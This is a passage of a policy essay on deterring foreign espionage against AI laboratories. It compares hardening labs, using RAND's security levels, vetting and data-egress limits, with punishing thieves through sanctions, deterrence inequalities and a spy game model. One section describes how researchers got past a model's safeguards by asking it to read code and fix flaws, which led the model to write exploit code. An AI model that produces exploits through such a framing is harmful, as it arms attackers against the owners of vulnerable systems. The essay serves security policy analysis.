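# Deterring foreign espionage against AI research: consequences for the spy versus hardening the target

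## What foreign spies seek from AI developers, and two ways for a state to respond

Foreign intelligence services and foreign companies try to obtain the work of the leading AI developers, most of them private American firms such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A government can respond in two broad ways. The first, *hardening*, is to help the companies make theft more difficult by vetting staff, guarding networks and limiting access to the most valuable files. The second, *consequences*, is to punish theft afterwards by naming those responsible, expelling intelligence officers, prosecuting agents and freezing the assets of firms that gain from it. Governments do some of both, and the dispute is over how much each can achieve.

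Advocates of consequences start from the limits of what companies can do alone. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a 2026 article on Chinese laboratories' copying of American models, argues that private defences cannot change the incentives of laboratories that gain a great deal and lose almost nothing. Specialists in AI security seem to agree that company defences leave a gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, who placed a national deterrence strategy among the field's ten most important tasks. The strategy did not make their list of the ten most cost-effective tasks, which weighed importance against the effort required and the attention a task already receives.

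### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and Gekker and colleagues put the research investment behind the most advanced ones in the billions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and can run the model at once, given enough computing power. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, US export controls on advanced chips have left China, the focus of most of the literature, with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the shortage probably makes finished weights more attractive, though it would still limit how widely a thief could use them.

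The developer also permanently loses control over how a stolen copy is used, whereas it can close the account of a customer who misuses a model. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the theft of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken a government's ability to respond to an emergency involving that model.

Stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only four to seven months behind the frontier, as Lawfare reported. Someone who steals a model already on public sale therefore gains perhaps half a year over the free ones. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, accordingly argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased models.

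Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train better models, are useful only to someone with chips, data and competent engineers. But an insight can improve every model they train, whereas stolen weights give them only one model. Some insights are short enough to memorise. Spies stole comparable knowledge from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, when they gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium implosion bomb. Soviet physicists copied it for their first test in 1949. Other knowledge is closer to judgement, such as a sense of which experiments deserve computing time, and it leaves a developer only when the people who have it leave.

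Insights also spread without spying, because researchers change employers, publish papers and rediscover one another's results. Even if an owner keeps a secret, its lead will shrink. Once a foreign laboratory has the knowledge, others around it pick it up too. Just Security cites an analysis in which capabilities taken by a few Chinese laboratories reach others through published techniques and open-weight releases, a spread that controls on named companies cannot easily stop.

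Designs for chips and data centres take the longest to become useful. A chip design is of little use without a factory able to make the chip, and the export controls cover manufacturing equipment as well. Plans and software for a data centre help sooner, at least for a firm that already has chips and needs thousands of them to work together. The Google engineer Linwei Ding copied mostly files of this kind. Such plans could also help someone attack the facility, and Gekker and colleagues want a deterrence strategy to cover sabotage of AI infrastructure as well as theft.

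Model outputs, the answers that developers sell, are another target. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, chosen to suit the skills it wants, and trains a weaker model on the responses. The weaker model's gains are hard to measure. CNAS notes that a proper test would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require material that outside analysts do not have. CNAS argues that the gains are large, partly by inferring that well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to keep distilling if it did not help. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much of any particular model's ability came from an American one.

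### Insiders, intrusions and distillation

Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse their legitimate access. Tromblay (2025) distinguishes three kinds in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study of Chinese economic espionage for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Some take files to a new job, some stay and keep passing material, and some give someone else access. Tromblay rates insiders the most damaging route. That ranking is less certain than the existence of the problem, because the cases behind it come largely from American prosecutions, which over-represent careless spies. Still, it seems clear that only people can carry knowledge that nobody has written down.

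Spies can use network intrusion to steal anything stored as a file, including model weights. Google announced in 2010 that hackers in China had stolen portions of its source code, in a campaign that also hit several dozen other corporations. Hackers can do all of this from their own country, out of reach of arrest. Gekker and colleagues add a variant called supply chain compromise, in which the attacker reaches a company through one of its trusted suppliers.

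*Unauthorised distillation* is distillation that breaks the terms set by the copied model's owner. The copier buys access to the model while concealing its identity, so it does not have to break in or recruit an insider. American developers have spent heavily on programmes against insiders and on protecting their weights, but CNAS points out that distillation gets round these defences because the copier never needs the weights.

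### Whether distillation counts as espionage

American agencies treat large-scale unauthorised distillation as theft and accused Chinese AI companies of it in September 2026. China rejected the accusation, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Distillation is a common technique with legitimate uses. CNAS gives the examples of the German firm Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI, which offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Unwelcome distillation also happens outside China. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his AI company, xAI, had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

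The rule a distiller breaks is often only a clause in a provider's terms of service. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects to basing federal sanctions on such clauses because they are private contracts that differ between providers, change frequently and often forbid low-risk conduct. Maldonado still supports sanctions, but sees the wrong as opening accounts by fraud, evading access controls and systematically extracting capabilities on behalf of a strategic competitor.

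Unauthorised distillation is also hard to call espionage because it may not involve a secret. US law defines economic espionage as the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. It is hard to call a model's answers trade secrets when the company will sell them to almost anyone with an account. The case is stronger for material that the company withholds, such as the step-by-step reasoning that many developers hide from users. CNAS regards unauthorised distillation as a serious national security threat but still lists it separately from industrial espionage. It is probably most accurate to call it fraud against a supplier, which becomes a problem between states when a government directs it, shelters it or uses the results.

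### Who steals, and what each has to lose

Intelligence services are the most familiar culprits. Tromblay describes China's main civilian service, the Ministry of State Security, whose Jiangsu bureau went after American aerospace technology, as well as Chinese military units that hack companies. Such a service fears losing its agents, having its methods exposed and seeing its officers expelled from foreign posts, but it has no export business to lose. An officer based in Nanjing loses little besides foreign travel if an American court indicts him.

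Companies' ties to state espionage are harder to establish. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, and Tromblay concludes that the private sector is complicit. The law shows that the state can demand help, but not that a given firm provided it. In some cases the link is specific. Tromblay cites Xu Zewei, who worked for a Shanghai technology company while taking hacking instructions from the ministry's Shanghai bureau. In others the link is vague. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the American agencies judged the distillation of 2024 to 2026 to have taken place "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", but this does not mean that the government ordered it.

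A commercial AI laboratory has customers, investors and suppliers, so losing access to chips, cloud services or payments in dollars can hurt it. The threat of these losses puts less pressure on a laboratory that has state backing. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Maldonado's article, cautions that export controls and sanctions may do little against state-backed efforts if these measures become one more cost of doing business.

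Individual thieves act "for patriotism or profit", as Tromblay puts it. Chinese talent programmes, which recruit scientists and engineers working abroad, have combined the two motives. Some thieves have no state behind them. CNN reports Google's finding that model weights and rented computing capacity attract extortion and theft of resources as well as espionage. An engineer living in California could realistically go to prison and lose a career, a home and perhaps a residence permit. That threat lapses once the engineer has left for their home country. It also matters less to someone acting from conviction, as most of the Manhattan Project spies were. Jailing an engineer may not deter whoever commissioned the theft, because the intelligence service loses one source and can look for another.

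### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed the vocabulary for these choices during the Cold War. He described deterrence broadly, as a power to dissuade that works through the threat of a sanction or the promise of a reward and need not involve military force (quoted in De Spiegeleire, Holynska et al., 2018, *Reimagining Deterrence*). His detailed theory was narrower, and his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) deals with military attack.

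*Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages it by threatening to retaliate against whoever commits it. For Snyder, denial meant forces able to stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant nuclear retaliation. For an AI laboratory, denial means hardening the laboratory against spies, and punishment means consequences for the spies. Snyder also separated deterrence, which acts on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces what the enemy is able to do. Hardening does both, because a well-guarded laboratory may discourage a spy from trying and may stop one who tries anyway. A threat of punishment protects the laboratory only if it deters the spy.

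Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets out a condition for success that the American scholar Alexander George devised. Deterrence is likely to hold when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost to the attacker, R the damage the attacker expects to suffer and B the benefit of the attack. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at one in four, cost and damage together must exceed three times the benefit.

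The right-hand side counts the benefit only when no retaliation follows. That fits an invader who would lose the prize to retaliation, but a thief who has copied a model's weights keeps them even if the victim retaliates. For theft, the condition is closer to p(C + R) > sB, where s is the chance that the theft succeeds. At the same one-in-four chance of punishment, deterring a thief certain of success now takes a penalty of more than four times the benefit. If hardening cuts the chance of success to a half, the penalty only has to exceed twice the benefit. Real governments do not calculate like this, and nobody can put a reliable figure on B for a frontier model. But the inequality shows that hardening and consequences affect the same decision, and that more of one reduces how much of the other is needed.

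Credibility, the extent to which the other side believes a threat, is mostly a problem for punishment, as Yamashita explains in a comparison of the two kinds of deterrence drawn from Snyder. Denial is almost certain to operate if an attack comes, and the attacker can estimate the damage fairly easily. Punishment may hurt far more, but the attacker can doubt that it will come, because the punisher has reasons to hesitate. During the Cold War, the punisher risked nuclear counter-retaliation. The risks of punishing AI theft are milder. Sanctions on a Chinese laboratory, as Just Security acknowledges, would also burden American cloud providers and firms that have built products on its models. Snyder allowed that the line between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp, and thought that forces meant for denial could make a threat of punishment more believable.

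### How espionage differs from military attack

Espionage is harder to detect and trace than an invasion. A copied file stays where it was, so the owner may discover the theft years later or never. Gekker and colleagues observe that even when a government does find out, it can usually identify the culprit with more confidence than it can prove the case in public. The p in the inequality is therefore the product of the chances that the victim notices the theft, that investigators trace it to its source, and that the government then chooses to act.

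Foreign services probe American companies constantly, and no plausible threat will stop them all. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, had to work every time, because a single failure would have ended the policy. Gekker and colleagues set the more modest aim of making hostile acts against AI developers less frequent and less severe. A still more modest aim is *shaping*, or steering how and against whom a rival spies without expecting the spying to stop.

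Finally, nearly every state spies, including those that would punish others for it. As Lawfare points out, governments that now class model weights and training data as national security assets have a strong interest in legal protection they have long resisted. They resisted it because it would restrict their own operations abroad. A rule that placed foreign AI laboratories off limits would bind American and European intelligence services as well as Chinese ones.

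## Hardening the laboratories: what it can achieve and what it costs

The first argument for hardening is that nobody can recall a copied file, even by jailing the thief. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND counted at least one occasion, and arguably two, on which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. RAND put the computing cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million.

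Hardening also works against thieves nobody has identified, whereas a government cannot punish a theft it does not know about. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years.

Some writers conclude that AI laboratories need the same protection as military sites. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for War on the Rocks, the political scientist Arnold (2025) likens them to private nuclear facilities. Arnold calls prosecutions such as that of a Google engineer "fundamentally reactive", because they catch spies only after they have got in. Arnold proposes leaving low-risk models alone and requiring transparency and safety testing for riskier ones. Developers of the most dangerous models would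 work in data centres audited by the government, treat their methods as state secrets and employ staff with federal clearance, and the government would share the cost. Arnold's account of current security relies largely on an April 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI, which describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. The report also describes a way to work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use, though this may be much harder with a frontier model.

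In the Foreign Affairs essay *America's Endangered AI* (2026), Heiding and Inglis similarly call for one binding set of minimum controls for frontier laboratories, covering weight storage, training and insider access, much as governments regulate nuclear security. They cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and write that the United States failed to protect its assets in every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a catalogue of thefts leaves out failed attempts. Heiding and Inglis also want sanctions and prosecutions, so they do not see hardening as a substitute for consequences.

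### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a laboratory needs depends on who is trying to steal from it. RAND interviewed 32 specialists in security and AI, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the protection that would stop the matching class.

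| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, a modern cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, frequent software updates, outside security reviews |
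| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Fewer people with access, a restricted interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even in use, four independent security layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent security layers |

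RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment. Disgruntled researchers do not have $1 million to spend, but they can already enter the laboratory with their own passes.

RAND defined the higher security levels with less confidence. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. Its interviewees largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

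A frontier model's weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they take up terabytes. A device that physically limits how much data can leave a room may therefore stop a thief who has beaten every other defence. Sending out one terabyte at 100 kilobytes a second would take nearly four months. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A company could hardly serve millions of customers over a link that slow, so such a tight cap suits only models it uses internally.

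Outsiders know little about which level each developer has reached, partly because a company cannot responsibly publish the details of its defences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), who extended RAND's scale from weights to training methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, suggest only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. According to Heiding and Inglis, Anthropic reportedly requires several employees, each with a separate key, to approve access to its most sensitive weights. RAND lists approval by several people among its SL3 measures, but a developer needs more than that one measure to reach SL3.

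### What the highest level would require

The most detailed account of SL5 is a March 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into force within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the work that a developer would have to start years ahead.

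The developer would do its sensitive work in rooms that meet the US government's building rules for handling secret intelligence. These rooms normally have no windows, and shielding blocks the faint radio signals from computers, which an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct data. Staff would enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and could not use wireless devices inside.

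The network in these rooms would have no connection to the internet. Weights would sit in separate enclaves on the network, each confined to one building and running only code that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers would try out new ideas elsewhere on the network. Data too large for an enclave's capped link would have to travel on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might rule out training one model across several sites.

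The chips would have to protect the model even from the computer around them, by decrypting the weights only inside the processor and resisting physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, depends on a separate processor to protect its memory, and chip makers do not promise security against physical attack. New features take years to design into a chip, so a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late.

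Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the rooms unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Checks for the top two clearances would include interviews with the candidate and referees, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state intelligence service, or whether the government would have to help. Training data has to come in from outside, and they concede that nobody has a robust way to detect malicious material hidden in it.

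The draft is mainly for a laboratory whose models do much of its research and are worth more used internally than sold. RAND likewise exempted models in commercial use from full isolation, and said serving customers at SL5 would take further research. SL5 therefore suits unreleased models better, and the theft of those models would also give a rival the longest lead.

### Slower research and the bill for security

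Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the first two levels impose a minimal burden, that the third brings noticeable constraints, and that the fourth and fifth would probably change how a company works. Protecting methods is more burdensome than protecting weights because methods turn up in code, documents and conversation, so the rules have to cover more of employees' daily lives. The fourth level includes strict limits on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, reviews of social media use and screening of staff as they leave secure workspaces. The fifth adds a ban on remote work on protected methods, living quarters on site, and a rule that nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule may do the most damage to research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

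The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether all this is worth it, though neither side generally denied that strong security is needed or that it has drawbacks. Much depends on how long a secret would keep its value. Years of living on site are hard to justify for a method that rivals will rediscover within months. Slowing research also helps rivals catch up. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier, a laboratory that delays its own work by half a year may lose about as much as it would from the theft of a model already on sale. Some writers also think that rivals benefit from seeing something of each other's projects, which would count against perfect security even if it had no other drawbacks.

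The company would pay for the security, but much of the harm from a theft might fall on the public, so a company acting in its own interest will spend too little. Gekker and colleagues therefore want public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and, as they disclose, could profit from their recommendations, but the economic argument holds regardless. A company that hardens its laboratories alone also falls behind its competitors. The binding rules that Heiding and Inglis propose would remove that disadvantage, at least among American firms.

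### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Hardening could also cause American laboratories to lose their foreign researchers, and a dispute in June 2026 suggested how. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

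On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The letter covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export rules already treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*). The requirement took effect at once. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

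Anthropic complied but objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government's side is harder to assess because the government did not publish the letter at the time, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

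On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

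The published accounts describe a fear of misuse, not a theft, so the episode is poor evidence about whether access controls stop spies. It does show how blunt a rule based on nationality can be when a company cannot check nationality. Two and a half weeks was also too short to show whether foreign researchers would leave, though they had reason to worry. According to a news report cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order. Just Security adds that the settlement covered only the two models, so the government could do the same to another laboratory.

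### Vetting staff instead of excluding them

Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited by Just Security. In a separate count of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. A ban would drive some of these people to foreign competitors, above all in China. They would take what they know with them, which could spread the American methods the ban was meant to protect.

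Just Security prefers the technology control plans that defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades. Such a plan records who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Most employees would need only basic checks. Staff who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would be asked about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. The few who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. Laboratories would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses, because a model can generate controlled information that no stored file contains.

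California law, which covers most frontier laboratories, complicates vetting. An employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose its scope, obtain written consent and offer a copy of the report. A specialist on economic espionage told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since the candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter listed help with vetting among the assistance agencies could offer.

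Some roles would still need an export licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending, and the existing exceptions for partner countries do not cover Chinese nationals. Vetting people by their contacts and conduct still seems better targeted than excluding them by nationality, which would not stop an American from selling secrets. The main weakness of vetting is that an employee may pass every check and later give in to bribery or blackmail, so the checks have to continue after hiring.

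### What hardening leaves open

Some staff have to work with the secrets, and no level of hardening removes the need to trust them. Separating a company's projects with cryptographic barriers limits the damage from an agent planted by a foreign service, who should then get only one project's secrets. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that such agents remain difficult to detect, and that even government-style clearances are an imperfect defence.

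Ideas are even harder to contain. RAND had focused on weights partly because an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 specialists, who consistently ranked human intelligence, such as bribery, planted job candidates and coaxing people to talk, as the most serious threat. The idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The specialists judged that even amateurs could exploit several routes, including careless former employees and exposed passwords.

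Hardening also does little to prevent distillation, because the copier buys answers that the company wants to sell. RAND recommended limiting the number of queries made with one set of login details, but a copier can open many accounts. The developer could reduce the risk further by hiding more of what the model produces or serving fewer people, but either would lose it business.

Defenders of hardening reply that partial hardening is still worthwhile. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the size that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the size that SL5 should stop. A laboratory at SL4 could therefore force a foreign service to use one of its few top-priority operations, leaving fewer for other targets. By the earlier inequality, a lower chance of success also reduces the penalty needed to deter the attempt.

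These budgets probably overstate the cost to a state, as RAND points out, because an intelligence service uses the same tools and infrastructure in many operations. Strong security in one area also does not make up for weak security in another. If a developer spends heavily on network security but little on staff security, a foreign service may simply recruit an employee instead of hacking in.

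## The argument for making espionage costly

A threat of punishment works against every route into a laboratory at once. A company has to guard its network, its staff and its customer accounts separately, but a foreign government that fears sanctions has the same reason to hold back whichever route it would have used. The case for relying on such threats rests on six premises:

1. Whoever sponsors a theft weighs the likely gains against the likely costs.
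2. The victim's government can find out who the sponsor is.
3. The government can take away something the sponsor values.
4. The sponsor believes that the government will do so.
5. The sponsor expects the government to leave it alone if it does not steal.
6. Punishing thieves costs the victim's country less than near-perfect security would.

The sponsor may be an intelligence service, a ministry or a company, and a premise that holds for a company with customers abroad may not hold for an intelligence service.

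Proponents made the argument about AI most directly after February 2026, when Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Other accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned within hours. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that such defences leave the thief's expected cost near zero, and calls on the US government to raise it in stages, from export restrictions up to freezing the Chinese laboratories' assets. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise suggests that the government consider export restrictions and sanctions.

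### When theft pays

Adding the cost of the operation to the earlier inequality for theft gives a fuller condition. Theft pays if

pB − C − qS > 0

where p is the chance that the theft succeeds, B the gain from it, C the cost of the operation, q the chance that the victim's government catches, identifies and punishes the sponsor, and S the sponsor's loss from the punishment. (George's inequality used p for the chance of retaliation and C for part of the damage it does.) To deter the theft, S has to exceed (pB − C)/q.

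Suppose an unreleased model is worth $1,000 million to a foreign government, and stealing it would cost $20 million, twice the budget RAND assigned to a standard operation by a leading state service. The operation has an even chance of success and a one-in-ten chance of leading to punishment. The sponsor can expect to gain $480 million before any punishment, so the penalty, S, must exceed $4,800 million to deter the theft. These figures are invented, but they show how the required penalty changes when the laboratory hardens its defenses or the government catches more thieves.

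| Situation | p | C | q | S must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security, punishment rare | 0.5 | $20 million | 0.1 | $4,800 million |
| Weak security, punishment more likely | 0.5 | $20 million | 0.3 | $1,600 million |
| Strong security, punishment rare | 0.1 | $50 million | 0.1 | $500 million |
| Strong security, punishment more likely | 0.1 | $50 million | 0.3 | about $167 million |

Hardening alone cuts the required penalty to roughly a tenth, and tripling the chance of punishment cuts it to a third. Together they cut it to about a twenty-ninth, because the two effects multiply. Some security measures, such as access logs, both make theft harder and leave evidence of who tried it. If hardening reduced the chance of success to one in twenty and an attempt cost the thief $50 million, theft would not pay even without punishment, though few laboratories could be that confident about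 their own staff.

A company can also reduce B by shortening its product cycles, so that a copied technology is already out of date. Akoto, who teaches global security at American University, recommends this approach. Halving the value of the stolen model in the first row of the table would reduce the required penalty to $2,300 million.

In the inequality, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but real offenders seem to care more about the chance. *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a 2009 RAND book, cites the economist Gary Becker, who reported in 1968 that this view was common among people with judicial experience but that no prominent theory explained it. According to the book, harsh punishment can make up for a low chance of catching anyone, but only within reason, because people regard rare and severe punishments as disproportionate. The first row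 requires a penalty nearly five times the value of the stolen model, which a government would struggle to justify.

### Whether sponsors calculate

Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, warns that deterrence presumes "a high order of rationality and calculability", which some leaders may lack. Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, finds that research on deterring cyber operations is mostly deductive, because scholars lack large data sets and access to operational details. Intelligence scholars have not settled whether cyber espionage can be deterred, or whether states should try.

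The premise can withstand much of this, because sponsors do not need to calculate exactly. They only need to steal less, or choose less damaging targets, when theft brings heavier consequences. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* compares much of what happens in cyberspace to crime, which states deter imperfectly, and describes nuclear deterrence as a misleading model. But the comparison with crime is not entirely encouraging. Soesanto quotes the European police agency Europol, which concluded in 2021 that even far-reaching disruption of criminal networks had little long-term effect on organised crime.

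Another objection is that Chinese companies do weigh gains against penalties, but American penalties cannot change the most important part of that calculation. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes how Chinese cities reward companies for building AI with Chinese chips. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of computing costs for companies that use these chips and 30 per cent for those that do not. When the United States restricts chip exports, companies depend more on subsidised Chinese computing and have more reason to follow the state's priorities. They then use every available means, including distillation, to reach the performance that earns further support, which leads to calls for tighter controls. In the inequality, a measure meant to increase S also increases B.

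Sun concedes that this loop would break if Chinese chips fell too far behind to train competitive models, and that prosecutions do change the calculations of would-be offenders. Sun also argues that companies blocked from distillation would turn to legal methods, such as their own research and open models. That would be a success for a policy against theft. Sun's objection therefore applies more strongly to using export controls to hold back Chinese AI in general than to punishing particular thefts.

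### Spying up to a tolerated limit

The people who carry out espionage may not share their government's priorities. A trade sanction hurts the economy, but an intelligence officer's career may depend on the intelligence the officer collects. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) builds a formal model on this assumption and quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger's view that all intelligence agencies become "rogue elephants".

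In the model, two states each have a case officer who spies on the other state and an executive who decides how to respond to foreign spies. In every round, each officer chooses how hard to spy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The officer gains that amount, and the other state loses it. The same number is the chance that the other state's executive discovers the spying. An executive who discovers it can either expose the operation, which ends both the spying and the friendly relations, or ignore it and keep a benefit α, such as the value of continued trade.

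Ignoring the spy brings α at once, but the spying continues. If the officer spies at level x, the executive loses x in every later round and recovers α only in the rounds when the spying comes to light, an average loss of x(1 − α). With δ as the weight that everyone gives to the next round compared with this one, the executive will tolerate spying up to the limit

L = α(1 − δ) / [δ(1 − α)]

The more a state values good relations, the more spying it tolerates. If δ is 0.6, increasing α from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the limit from 0.44 to 0.67. This fits the modest aim of shaping espionage more than the hope of stopping it, since officers keep spying but hold back enough to avoid a public break.

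Officers hold back only if many rounds of limited spying are worth more to them than one round at full strength followed by exposure. If α falls to 0.3, the limit drops to 0.29. A long run of spying at that level has a present value of 0.71 to the officer, compared with 1 for taking everything at once, so the officer takes everything. An officer might be tempted in the same way to steal an unreleased frontier model, because a single success could be worth more than years of smaller ones.

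To illustrate the model, bin Oslan and Johnson use the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted American aviation companies through their employees, including an engineer at GE Aviation. An American court convicted Xu in 2021, but the United States did not break off trade with China. They think Xu was too greedy and sloppy to ignore. This is plausible, but nobody measured the limit beforehand, and one could explain almost any prosecution this way.

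They also compare two ways of punishing spies. Under the first policy, the government penalises every officer it detects, at an equal cost to itself, even if it otherwise leaves relations as they are. In the example where α is 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the tolerated level of spying from 0.67 to 0.48, because the government now bears a cost even when it tolerates a spy. Under the second policy, the government bears the cost of punishment only when it exposes the operation and ends relations. This gives it another reason to ignore spying, and the tolerated level rises to 0.93. They conclude that states do better with clear, regularly applied laws.

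The equations in their 2024 manuscript also show a weakness in that policy. Punishing every detected officer reduces the rewards of limited spying and all-out theft by the same proportion, so it gives an officer no new reason to choose limited spying. Meanwhile, the lower limit makes limited spying less attractive. If the penalty in the example rises to 0.4, the officer does better to take everything at once. Punishing only officers who exceed the limit does give them a reason to stay below it.

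Real governments have some control over their spies, which the model leaves out. Punishing a state gives its leaders a reason to restrain its intelligence officers, while arresting or exposing an officer affects that officer directly. A government that doubts whether a rival state controls its intelligence services would therefore want to threaten both the state and its officers.

### Thieves who hide behind one another

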